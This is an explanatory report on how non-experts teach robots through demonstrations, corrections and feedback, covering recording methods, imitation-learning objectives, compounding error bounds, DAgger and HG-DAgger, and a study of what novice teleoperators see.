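# How non-experts teach robots: human-in-the-loop methods, the abilities they require, and who controls the result

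## What it means for a non-expert to teach a robot

In robot learning from people, a robot gains or changes a skill through a person's demonstrations, instructions or feedback on its attempts, without that person writing code. Researchers call this human-in-the-loop learning when the person stays involved as the robot learns. The work began in factories in the early 1980s and has since spread to homes, hospitals and cars. Much of it is meant for people with no engineering training.

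Suppose a household robot with one arm and a camera is emptying a dishwasher. It puts the cups in the cupboard above the sink because most kitchens in its maker's data had them there. Its owner keeps her cups on a shelf by the kettle, except for a child's cup, which has to stay low enough for the child to reach. She wants the robot to do the same.

Many times a second, the robot receives an *observation*, which consists of a camera image and readings of its joint positions. It then performs an *action*, usually a small one such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The *policy* is the rule that determines which action follows from an observation. In current robots it is usually a neural network, whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and *training* means adjusting those numbers. A *rollout* is a run in which the robot does a task, such as putting a cup away,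 without its owner's help.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loop. At time step t the world is in a state sₜ, the robot takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. A policy π maps each state to an action or, if chance plays a part, to a probability for each possible action. The robot's observation differs from the state whenever something is out of sight. For example, the shelf may already be full behind its closed door. Teaching the robot about the cups means changing π so that its rollouts end at the right shelf.

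The maker could not have settled this beforehand with more data from other kitchens. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) treats tidying as a matter of one user's preferences, since no universal standard exists. *EgoAsk* (2026) adds ownership, sentimental value and the purpose a particular person gives an object. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), the robot first decides whether a new object belongs on the furniture at all, because leaving a cup alone can be better than putting it in the wrong place.

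### Task, robot, teaching: what a non-expert knows

A non-expert, in this report, is someone without training in robotics or machine learning, though they may have done the task for thirty years. A robot's owner knows exactly where her cups go, but she may not know how the robot represents a shelf, or which examples would lead a learning algorithm to the rule she has in mind. The word "non-expert" tends to blur the difference between these kinds of knowledge. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (nineteen researchers in all), distinguishes them by assuming that the teacher has some expertise in the task, but not necessarily in robotics, machine learning or teaching.

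In one imagined case, a humanoid takes elderly patients through exercises between physiotherapy sessions. The therapist knows which movements help a healing fracture and doesn't need to know what a neural network is. The patient shouldn't prescribe exercises, but only the patient knows at what height the arm starts to hurt, which is also knowledge of the task. In another case, a household robot asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car.

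People can often judge whether a task was done well without being able to do it themselves. Someone with a bad tremor may struggle to pour a drink but can still tell a good pour from a spill. Celemin and colleagues say one advantage of interactive methods is that people who demonstrate a task poorly can still teach it.

There is evidence that teaching is a skill of its own. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, trained novices to teach simple motor skills to a robot. The trained group then taught better, including skills that the training had not covered. If knowing the task were enough to teach it well, the training would have made little difference.

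Studies use the word "novice" for people with different kinds of inexperience. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) had 16 participants, of whom 14 had never taught a robot by demonstration but only 9 had never interacted with one. At least five were therefore new to the teaching method but not to robots. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) reports experience separately for each teaching method. Of its eight participants, seven had never driven a robot by gestures, and five had never taught one by moving its arm by hand. A result about novices using one method may therefore come partly from people who are new only to that method.

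### Four conditions for interactive learning

Baraka and colleagues set four minimum conditions for what they call human-interactive robot learning:

1. At least one robot interacts with at least one human.
2. The robot learns through this interaction, or as a result of it, so that its performance on a given task rises over time.
3. The human acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
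4. The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the human's input.

Suppose the owner moves the robot's arm to the kettle shelf a few times, lets it try alone, sees it put the child's cup too high, and demonstrates that cup again. This meets all four conditions. The last condition most often decides whether something counts as teaching. It would not be met if she had recorded fifty examples on Monday and never looked at the robot again, because nothing the robot did could have affected what she showed it. Baraka and colleagues point out that much of the research on learning from demonstrations works this way. People still commonly call it teaching, and it uses most of the same methods as the interactive kind.

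The conditions allow any learning algorithm, but the robot must learn from the exchange itself. A robot that chats with visitors qualifies if it trains a sentiment classifier during the conversation on what people express in response to its actions, but not if it only runs a ready-made one.

The second condition is awkward for studying beginners because it makes success part of the definition. On a strict reading, an owner who spends an evening teaching the robot and leaves it worse at handling cups has not taken part in interactive learning. It makes more sense to read the condition as the aim of the exchange, so that failed lessons still count.

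### Teaching signals

A teaching signal is anything a person does that the robot learns from. Baraka and colleagues find four main types in the literature, though the terms for them are often inconsistent.

| Signal | What the owner does about the cups | Drawbacks, according to Baraka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm from the dishwasher to the kettle shelf | Covers few situations; the teacher must be able to do the task |
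| Correction | Pushes the arm away from the cupboard while it is moving | The teacher must identify the error accurately; gives an incomplete picture of the behaviour |
| Evaluation | Presses "bad" when a cup lands above the sink | Gives no specific guidance; can vary with the person and with their attention |
| Ranking | Watches two attempts and picks the better one | Gives no absolute measure; tells the robot little when the attempts are alike |

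A demonstration gives the learning algorithm a set of state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what the teacher did in it. A correction also indicates an action, but the teacher usually gives it after watching the learner. Evaluation and ranking indicate only how good the behaviour was, not what to do instead. Ranking helps when nobody can say what the best behaviour would be, but it is difficult when all the options are bad. Baraka and colleagues give the example of tuning an exoskeleton for comfort, where a wearer who has tried two bad gaits will struggle to say which was less bad.

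Celemin and colleagues classify feedback in two ways. It can concern how well the robot did or what it should do, and it can be absolute or relative. Pressing "bad" is an absolute judgement, while picking the better of two attempts is a relative one. Corrections can also be either. Taking over the arm and placing the cup is an absolute correction, while a nudge to the left is relative because it only gives the robot a direction. Relative feedback takes less mental effort from the teacher, but it carries less information, so the robot may need much more of it. The designer's choice of signal therefore partly determines how much work the teacher has to do.

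Language can carry any of the four signals, so it is better thought of as a channel than as a fifth signal. "A bit higher" is a correction, "well done" is an evaluation, and "the first way was better" is a ranking. People can also use language to give a reason, such as "the child has to reach the cup", which they cannot do by pushing the robot's arm. A few less common inputs don't fit any of the four signals, such as choosing the order in which the robot practises its tasks or marking which parts of a picture matter.

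### Who starts the exchange

In human-led teaching, the person decides when to step in. Celemin and colleagues represent the feedback at each time step with two variables, gₜ, which is 1 if the person gave feedback and 0 if not, and hₜ, which holds the content of the feedback. Most of the time gₜ is 0. The owner decides when it becomes 1, so she has to be watching when the cup goes astray.

In robot-led teaching, the robot asks the teacher for input. It might stop with an unfamiliar bowl in its gripper and request a demonstration, or replay two ways of stacking plates and ask which the teacher prefers. The teacher doesn't have to keep watching the robot, but the system needs some measure of the robot's uncertainty, and every question interrupts someone. Mixed systems combine robot-led and human-led teaching. Baraka and colleagues say the choice depends on the setting, especially on how much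 interruption and mental load the person can tolerate and how much safety and efficient learning matter for the robot.

A robot that detects its own uncertainty does not have to ask the user for help. The system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* queries a large language model when its small model of the user's preferences is uncertain. This spares the user a question, but it also replaces her answer with a general model's guess about people's homes.

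### Programming, giving orders and supplying data

A teacher provides examples or judgements, and an algorithm works out a rule that fits them, whereas a programmer writes the rule directly. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, says the method is meant to let people who know a task reprogram the robot themselves, without using a computer language or calling in an outside specialist each time. The teacher does not have to state the goal. According to Celemin and colleagues, the true objective often exists only in her head, and the algorithm optimises a substitute computed from her feedback. The substitute can differ from what she meant, and she may find out only when the robot acts on what it has learned.

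Giving a robot an order does not change its policy. According to *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's sales page for its humanoid NEO, owners can give the robot a list of chores or a spoken command. For a chore NEO does not know, they can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through the work, so the teaching signals come from the expert rather than the owner.

Other people supply data that somebody else later uses to train a robot. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports on men and women who send robot developers recordings of themselves doing housework. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes Tau, a company that offers inexpensive cleaning by remotely operated robots in exchange for using customers' homes to train the robots. These customers do even less, since they contribute a dirty kitchen and video of it but give the robot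 no teaching signal.

Drawing a no-go zone on a robot vacuum's map falls just short of teaching. It has a lasting effect on what the vacuum does, but the owner has only set a value that the software follows, and no algorithm has to infer anything from her input. Baraka and colleagues likewise distinguish between a robot that people can customise through a simple interface and one that people can teach. If the owner instead lifted the vacuum off the same rug four evenings in a row and it began to avoid the rug, she would have taught it, perhaps unintentionally, which their definition expressly allows.

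"Not that one", said to a robot reaching for the wrong cup, is a correction if it changes what the robot does in future. If the robot takes the other cup but reaches for the wrong one again tomorrow, the remark was only an order. *Teaching Robots What Really Matters* (Bild, 2026) describes FLEX, a system from researchers at MIT and New York University that treats such remarks as corrections. In response to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop to the things the robot takes into account, then extends this to other electronics. The robot's software determines whether the same words work as an order or a correction, and the speaker may have no way of telling which it will be.

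In the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a reporter meets Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day at the San Francisco startup Encord driving a pair of robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee. Encord sells the recordings to robotics companies. Flores makes a teacher's decisions when he deletes the attempts in which he spills, moves the mug around and changes what stands on the counter. But the arms only follow his controls. Any policy trained on his recordings is developed later by a client, and he does not see its mistakes during the session, so his work does not meet the second and fourth conditions. He supplies data skilfully but does not teach a robot in the full sense. Encord also plans a centre from which operators will take control of working robots that get something wrong. Flores would be teaching in the full sense if he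 did that work and the robots learned from his takeovers.

### From factory play-back to interactive learning

Programming by demonstration began to attract manufacturers at the start of the 1980s as a way to cut the cost of programming and maintaining factory robots. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes the early systems, which had names such as teach-in, guiding and play-back. A person moved the arm through the job by remote control while the system stored the gripper's position, the forces on the object and the locations of obstacles and the target. Software then divided the recording into subgoals connected by simple point-to-point movements. To handle differences between demonstrations, it converted the sequence into if-then rules over symbols such as "close-to" and "grasp-object". Someone had to define these symbols in advance, for example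 by setting a number for how close "close-to" was, and the definitions determined much of what the robot learned from the demonstration.

In 1994 Muench and colleagues proposed using machine learning to recognise the basic skills in a recording, and asked what role the user should have in the learning. In these early systems the user could already judge a robot's attempt and add examples for situations that the first ones had missed. Cameras, data gloves and guiding the arm by hand gradually replaced the older remote controls, statistical models such as neural networks came to do much of the generalising, and the name "imitation learning" replaced the old one. In 2008 Billard and colleagues thought that fast, user-friendly teaching might be possible very soon, but in 2022 Celemin and colleagues found that robots were still mostly limited to expert programmers. Interest in keeping the teacher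 in the loop had grown in the meantime. DAgger, an influential method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, asks the teacher for the right action in situations that the learner's own policy has led to.

By 2025, Baraka and colleagues saw the search for a general-purpose robot trained on massive datasets as a new threat to this line of work. They doubt that the data will arrive in time, calculating that at 30 frames a second, matching the trillions of samples behind a large language model would take over 1,000 years of recording. But a thousand robots running day and night would need only about a year, and the Miami Herald reports more than 40 state-owned collection facilities in China alone. Baraka and colleagues also argue that, however much data is collected, robots will keep meeting situations and personal preferences that nobody recorded beforehand, and the people who live or work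 with the robots will have to adjust them.

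## Showing the robot how to do a task

A camera in the kitchen can easily record the observations in a demonstration, but the actions are harder to get. The owner of the dishwasher robot knows how to put a cup on a shelf with her own hand, whereas the robot needs commands for its own arm and gripper. Celemin and colleagues call this the correspondence problem, and the methods of recording a demonstration differ mainly in how they deal with it.

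### Recording a demonstration

The most direct method is to take hold of the robot's arm and move it through the task while its motors cancel its weight. Researchers call this kinesthetic teaching. The robot records where its gripper went, but the recording contains no commands, since the person was moving the arm. The robot therefore has to repeat the motion by itself afterwards. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, calculate each action during this replay by subtracting the robot's current position from the recorded one:

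aₜ = pₜ(recorded) − pₜ(current)

Replaying the recorded positions works while the arm moves through empty space. It failed when the robot had to press the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser, because the positions don't show how hard the person was pushing. Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they ran a second replay that corrected for the error in the first. This dispensed the sanitiser but made the recorded actions jerky, and the policy trained on them did worse than policies trained on teleoperated data. Hand guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. However, all of these policies learned from a single practised demonstrator. Li and colleagues also collected recordings from beginners, but these were too noisy to include in their analysis of data quality.

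*How Should We Teach Robots?* gives more information about novices. Its eight participants taught a robot three tasks, using three methods for each. The robot then repeated the recorded motions in the same set-up without using a policy, so the results show only whether the recordings were usable.

| Task | Hand guiding | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88% (17 s) | 99% (26 s) | 93% (38 s) |
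| Touch a point with a probe | 83% (20 s) | 80% (39 s) | 72% (42 s) |
| Wrap a cable | 58% (24 s) | 53% (65 s) | 49% (75 s) |

The percentages are the share of replays that succeeded, and the times are the average length of a demonstration. With eight people, the differences in success rate could easily be due to chance. The differences in time are much larger, and every participant picked hand guiding as the easiest method. Most failures came from loose grasps or poor aim, and few came from misunderstanding the task.

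Hand guiding requires some strength and safe access to the robot. The teacher also has to watch the whole arm, since a novice can put the gripper in the right place but leave the elbow in a position that makes the next movement awkward. The 12 students in Li and colleagues' user study, half of whom had little or no experience of training robots, needed less practice with hand guiding than with teleoperation. They also found it the most physically tiring method, and most would have chosen teleoperation for collecting a large dataset, though these drawbacks matter less for someone who only wants to teach a robot a small task, such as where to put cups.

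In teleoperation, the person drives the robot through a controller, and the system records the commands directly. The hard part is turning an intended movement into those commands. Joystick users have to split the movement into separate shifts and turns, and some participants in *How Should We Teach Robots?* had to stop and think about which button to press. A virtual-reality controller follows the hand more naturally, but Li and colleagues' users disliked having to keep resetting its reference position to complete a rotation. *TeleDex* (2026) presents a system for steering a robot with a phone. Keyboard users in that study also had trouble with rotation. People produced successful demonstrations faster with the phone than with a keyboard or a 3D mouse, although they had used the older devices before and had never used anything like TeleDex.

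A person teleoperating a robot with a controller usually cannot feel when the robot touches something or when a joint reaches its limit. If they instead move a second, passive arm that the robot copies, they can at least feel the joint limits. But teleoperation requires a robot for every demonstration, as *HandUMI* (2026) points out, and so does hand guiding.

With a handheld gripper, people can record demonstrations without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents UMI, a 3D-printed gripper that a person holds and closes with a trigger. A small camera on the gripper films the task, and software calculates the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors. The robot later uses the same fingers, with a camera in the same place, so its images look almost identical to those in the demonstrations. By contrast, ordinary video of someone's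 hands contains no explicit actions, and hands look and move differently from a gripper. The parts for UMI, including the camera, cost $371. Policies trained on varied UMI demonstrations succeeded in 70% of tests in unfamiliar conditions.

A novice can start using such a gripper at once, but can't tell from it what the robot's arm can do. The owner may reach into the back of a cupboard at an angle the arm cannot manage. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons a motion can be impossible for the robot: the position is out of reach, a joint would have to move too fast, or the arm would hit itself. People normally discover the problem only after they have finished recording. In the processing that *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes, one impossible frame is enough to lose the entire demonstration. Recordings also fail for other reasons, such as poor tracking. *Kinematic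 Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites a report that fewer than 60% of recordings made with the original UMI survive processing.

People can apparently stay within a robot's limits if they can see them. Yin and colleagues attach a phone to the gripper, and its screen shows a virtual robot arm following the person's movements. The arm turns yellow near a limit and red beyond it, and the phone vibrates. They report that this feedback improved replay success, most of all for tossing objects. They also cite ARMADA, which shows a virtual robot while it tracks a person's hand. With that display, 71.1% of its recordings replayed successfully, compared with 1.3% without it.

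Tracking the person's bare hand requires no handheld device, but it involves the greatest mismatch between the human and robot bodies. According to *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* (2025), detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Many robot hands have far fewer motors, so software has to convert each human posture into the nearest one the robot can adopt. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, people using gestures also reported lost tracking and unintended vertical movements. *DexDirect* (2026) returns to guiding the arm by hand, even for robots with multi-fingered hands. In its user study, this method had a higher success rate than both TeleDex and a system that tracks the operator's wrist by camera on three of five tasks, including unplugging a USB device.

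### The imitation-learning objective

The usual way of turning demonstrations into a policy is behavioural cloning. For each recorded observation o, training adjusts the policy π so that its action comes close to the teacher's action a. In its simplest form, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, use as their baseline, training minimises

the average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all recorded pairs (o, a)

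where ‖π(o) − a‖ is the distance between the two actions. If the teacher moved the gripper 10 millimetres to the left and the policy's output is 7 millimetres, the squared gap is 9. The formula contains nothing about cups or shelves, or about whether the task succeeded. The recorded actions are the only standard.

Training a robot to minimize the average squared gap between its actions and the teacher's causes trouble when the teacher does different things in the same situation. If the owner sometimes carries a cup around the left side of the kettle and sometimes around the right, the output that minimizes this gap is the average of the two, which takes the cup straight into the kettle. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the average of several valid actions is often not valid.

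Diffusion policies, now a popular kind of robot policy, can avoid this. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, train one as follows:

1. Take an observation O and the short sequence of actions A that the teacher performed next.
2. Add random noise ε to the sequence, at a randomly chosen noise level k.
3. Give the network the observation, the noisy sequence and the noise level, and have it predict the noise.
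4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared gap ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖², where ε_θ is its prediction.

The noisy sequence is the teacher's actions plus the noise, so a network that can identify the noise can also recover the actions, and the objective is still to match the teacher. When the robot is working, it has no teacher's actions to start from, so the software starts with pure noise. It removes the predicted noise over several rounds (ten in the real-robot experiments) until it has a usable sequence. Different starting noise can produce different sequences, such as one that goes to the left of the kettle and one that goes to the right. The robot carries out part of the sequence before taking a new observation.

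Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. Pan and colleagues found little evidence that this was due to its handling of alternatives like the two ways around the kettle, as many researchers believe. On 28 benchmarks, they compared plain squared-error policies with flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well except on a few tasks that required high precision. The flow policies had not learned separate alternatives. When Pan and colleagues replaced each of the flow policies' outputs with an average of 64 samples, success at pushing a T-shaped block fell only from 97% to 95%. They attribute the flow policies' remaining advantage to producing an action in several supervised steps, with some noise during training.

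Datres and colleagues also find few genuine alternatives in the standard simulated benchmarks. There may well be more when three family members teach the same robot in a kitchen, so the question remains open for home use.

### How small errors compound

A policy can closely match the teacher on every recorded observation and still fail when it runs on its own. Suppose the owner has demonstrated the trip to the kettle shelf thirty times, always smoothly.

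1. On its own, the robot carries a cup slightly lower than she ever did.
2. Its camera now shows the edge of the shelf from an angle that appears in none of the thirty demonstrations.
3. Training did not constrain the policy's output for such an image, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the cup sinks further.
4. The images become less and less familiar, until the cup hits the shelf.

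Her skill is part of the problem. She never let the cup sink, so she never showed the robot how to recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case limit on the damage. Let ε now stand for the policy's error rate in the situations the teacher encountered, T for the number of steps in the task, and J for the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If π* is the teacher's policy, then

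J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be one if mistakes did not affect later steps. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every step could be wrong. For example, a policy might always get the first step wrong but get the other 99 right if it were in the teacher's position. Its error rate on the demonstrations is 1 in 100. But after that first mistake it may never be in the teacher's position again, so it could get every later step wrong too. For a task of 50 steps at the same error rate, the bound is 25, so doubling the length quadruples the possible number of mistakes.

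In most tasks, errors do less damage than that. A robot that carries a cup slightly too low, for example, often still gets it to the shelf. Ross and colleagues also mention a problem in which each prediction becomes the input for the next, where the same error rate and length lead to about 29 mistakes.

Later papers give both more and less favorable results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that if training error is measured differently and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the damage grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the total possible penalty is fixed, the damage need not grow with length at all. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that such results depend on matching the teacher's actions exactly most of the time. A learner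 can do this when choosing chess moves, but a robot's movements vary continuously and are always at least slightly off, and these small errors can multiply from step to step. The paper proves that for some tasks the error of a simple, smooth policy grows exponentially with length, even when the physical system tends to settle down after a disturbance.

In their simulations of such a system, a diffusion policy did better than plain squared-error imitation, and better still when it carried out actions in blocks of four or eight. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why blocks help. In the middle of a block, the robot does not react to its own drift, so it has fewer chances to make the drift worse. This requires a system that is stable without constant corrections from the policy,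 as an arm usually is when a low-level controller keeps it on its target positions.

For less stable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. This worked on simulated walking and running bodies, but novices might find it unpleasant to guide an arm that jolts at random. A person can also take over when the robot goes wrong, which adds examples from the situations its own errors lead to.

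### The PointHand study

The theory of compounding error takes the demonstrations as given. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the picture on a novice's screen affects the demonstrations and in turn the policy.

Their system, PointHand, tracks a person's hand and uses it to drive a simulated arm with a five-fingered robot hand that has six motorised joints. The task was to put a mug in a box. Operators watched on a flat screen, and the researchers drew the robot hand in one of three ways:

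- its real shape
- 11 points at the fingertips and finger joints, all in colour
- the same 11 points, with only the five on the thumb and index finger in colour and the rest in grey

The coloured points brightened as they neared the mug. The real hand covered much of the view, including where the fingers touched the mug, but the points left that spot visible.

One of the nineteen novices did not finish the practice stage within 45 minutes, which left six for each drawing. The novices practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used only the real shape. Each of the 22 people then made 100 attempts of up to 18.8 seconds, for a total of 2,200.

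Novices who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded 441 times out of 600, compared with 352 for those who saw all the points highlighted and 320 for those who saw the real hand. The thumb-and-finger group also reported the least mental effort, and their successful attempts were the most consistent on four of five measures of movement. Those who saw every point highlighted reported the most mental effort, so replacing the hand with points did not by itself make the task feel easier.

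Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on successful demonstrations only, using 100 at a time so that no group benefited from having more. One policy received the robot's joint readings and a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, which always showed the real hand. The other received only the positions, not the colours, of the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. The researchers repeated the training five times with different samples of demonstrations and gave each policy 60 simulated rollouts. The last two columns show how often the policies finished within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

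| What the operator saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy observing the scene | Policy observing the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand (novices) | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All points highlighted (novices) | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted (novices) | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

The novices who performed best produced the weakest novice data for the first policy and the strongest for the second. Their lead in the last column is only one percentage point, or about three rollouts in 300, and it disappears if the robot has 600 steps. The change between the two policies is stronger evidence than the ranking. Switching the policy's input to the points raised success by 11 percentage points for the thumb-and-index demonstrations, with gains in all five repetitions. It made almost no difference for the demonstrations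 with all points highlighted, although those operators also saw the same points as the policy. Showing the teacher what the robot observes was therefore not enough to produce the gain, and Yamaguchi and colleagues do not establish what else contributed.

The study has considerable limits. With six novices per drawing, the researchers ran no statistical tests on the demonstrations, and individual success rates varied widely within each group. They did test the policies, but only by comparing repeated training runs on the same people's data, which cannot show whether another six novices would produce the same pattern. The drawings with points both blocked less of the view and signalled contact, and either feature could have helped. The second policy also used a different kind of network and had unrealistically accurate information about the mug's position. These results all come from simulation.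 In a small trial on a physical robot, the scene-observing policy based on the thumb-and-index demonstrations succeeded 7 times out of 10, slightly more often than the others and the reverse of its place in the table, but ten attempts are too few to establish which policy is better.

### A perfect performance and a poor lesson

Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that operators rely on cues the policy does not receive, which makes consistent demonstrations look inconsistent in the robot's data. Suppose an owner teaches a robot to unload a dishwasher by guiding its arm by hand. Some mugs come out with water pooled in their upturned bases. She feels the extra weight and always tips those mugs, and only those, over the sink before putting them away. If the camera cannot see the water and the robot cannot measure the weight, the data show her tipping some mugs and not others, with nothing to explain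 the difference.

In the recordings, she now does two different things after seeing the same image. If three mugs in ten hold water, a policy trained on squared error will learn to tip every mug three tenths of the way, which is wrong whether or not the mug holds water. A diffusion policy that reproduces her behaviour will tip three mugs in ten, chosen at random. It will do the right thing 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), which is worse than the 70% it would get by never tipping a mug.

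More demonstrations would only teach the robot the proportion more accurately. Foster and colleagues' more optimistic result does not apply here, because it assumes that the robot could learn the teacher's policy, and this teacher's policy depends on something missing from the robot's observations. Datres and colleagues list such hidden factors among the reasons demonstrations contain different actions for the same observation. A successful demonstration can be a bad example for other reasons too, but in this case the teacher cannot notice the problem from her own performance.

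The methods that suit novices best may also be the most likely to rely on information the robot doesn't receive. Li and colleagues see the main benefit of hand guiding as letting the teacher feel contact through the arm. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) likewise favours handheld grippers that fit over the fingers, because a trigger gives the operator little sense of touch. Touch makes the task easier to perform, but a robot that learns only from camera images can't learn what the operator felt unless its effects are visible.

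A weight sensor in the robot's wrist would solve the problem of the wet mugs. Otherwise, the owner could teleoperate the robot using only its camera image. She would perform worse, but she could no longer act on a weight that the robot cannot sense. She could also change the task by tipping every mug over the sink, wet or dry, which takes a few extra seconds per mug but gives the robot a rule it can follow.

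## Correcting the robot by taking over or pushing it

Suppose the household robot is carrying a full cup across the kitchen table, and its path crosses over its owner's open laptop. She pushes the robot's arm to the left so that the cup goes around. A learning algorithm can use her push in two ways. It can store "move left" as the right action for what the camera showed at that moment, which makes the correction a very short demonstration. Or it can treat the push as evidence of what she wants overall, such as keeping drinks away from the laptop, and plan new paths that fit that preference.

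Under both readings, the robot carries the cup around the laptop as long as the laptop stays where it is. If she moves it to the other end of the table, the action stored under the first reading is of little use, because the camera no longer shows the scene it belongs to. Under the second reading, the robot has learned to value distance from the laptop and can plan a detour around the new spot. But a clumsy push does more harm under the second reading, because it changes the robot's goal instead of adding one poor example to thousands.

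### Labelling the situations the robot reaches

Small errors compound in policies trained only on demonstrations, partly because the teacher never showed how to recover from them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the software trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included.
3. For each situation the robot reached, the teacher gives the action she would have taken there.
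4. The software adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

If the robot lets the cup sink on the way to the shelf, the data will now contain an image of the sinking cup paired with an upward movement.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. When the training data came only from that person's own laps, adding more laps did not help, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, using about 1,000 images a round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

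Their worst-case limit for imitation without such labels, J(π*) + T²ε, allows 100 mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01. If the error rate instead holds in the situations that the robot's own policy leads to, the limit becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher performs all the remaining steps. The proof swaps the teacher for the robot one step at a time. Suppose the robot acts for the first 40 steps and the teacher for the other 60. Letting the robot take step 41 as well makes a difference only if its action differs from the teacher's. On average this happens with probability ε, and it then adds at most u. Getting from no robot steps to 100 takes 100 such swaps, so the extra cost is at most 100 × u × ε. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, that comes to 1 instead of 100. Doubling the length of the task now doubles the limit,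 where before it quadrupled.

The comparison slightly favors DAgger because ε is the error rate in the teacher's situations in the first formula, but in the robot's own situations in the second, where 0.01 is harder to reach. The extra labels are meant to lower the error rate in the robot's situations. Ross and colleagues prove that they do so with enough rounds, if some policy of the chosen kind can match the teacher on all the data collected.

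The value of u also depends on the task. If a cup is sagging, a teacher can put it back on course in a step or two, so u is small. But if the cup drops and breaks, no teacher can fix it, and every remaining step may count as a failure. With u = 100, the limit returns to 100.

### Taking over the controls

DAgger is awkward for human teachers. In its simplest form, the robot keeps control during step 2 while the teacher supplies actions that it doesn't carry out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people need to see the effect of their actions to perform them well. Some versions of DAgger share control by tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the teacher or the robot acts. This can feel like a lag in the controls, and people who sense that they have lost some control over a machine tend to overcorrect.

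In HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated"), the person watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble, brings it back to safety and returns control. At each step the robot's action is

aₜ = gₜ · (person's action) + (1 − gₜ) · (policy's action)

where gₜ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Only what the person does during takeovers goes into the training data. (Kelly and colleagues call the policy "the novice" and the person "the expert", which can confuse anyone looking for results about human novices.)

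Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded human actions and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had a larger share of control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the sense of lag made the human driver steer worse. They also ran a real car among simulated obstacles. The policy trained only on demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. This test covered only five arrangements of obstacles, and they see it mainly as a reason to run more trials.

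Kelly and colleagues give no error bound for HG-DAgger, and DAgger's linear bound does not automatically apply to it. The proof of that bound assumes that the teacher labels every situation the robot reaches, whereas HG-DAgger has labels only from the moments when someone steps in. If the owner overlooks a slow drift towards the edge of the shelf, the data will contain nothing about it. The method also depends on a person who recognises danger and reacts fast, and novices often get the timing wrong. Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't react reliably in this way.

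### Waiting for the robot to ask

A robot can instead hand over control itself. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases this decision on how novel and how risky the situation is, and works within a budget for human help. Such methods need a way to measure the robot's uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured how far their outputs differed. They recorded this disagreement at each human takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the records. In simulation, drives that began above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that began below it, and went off the road about 20 times as often.

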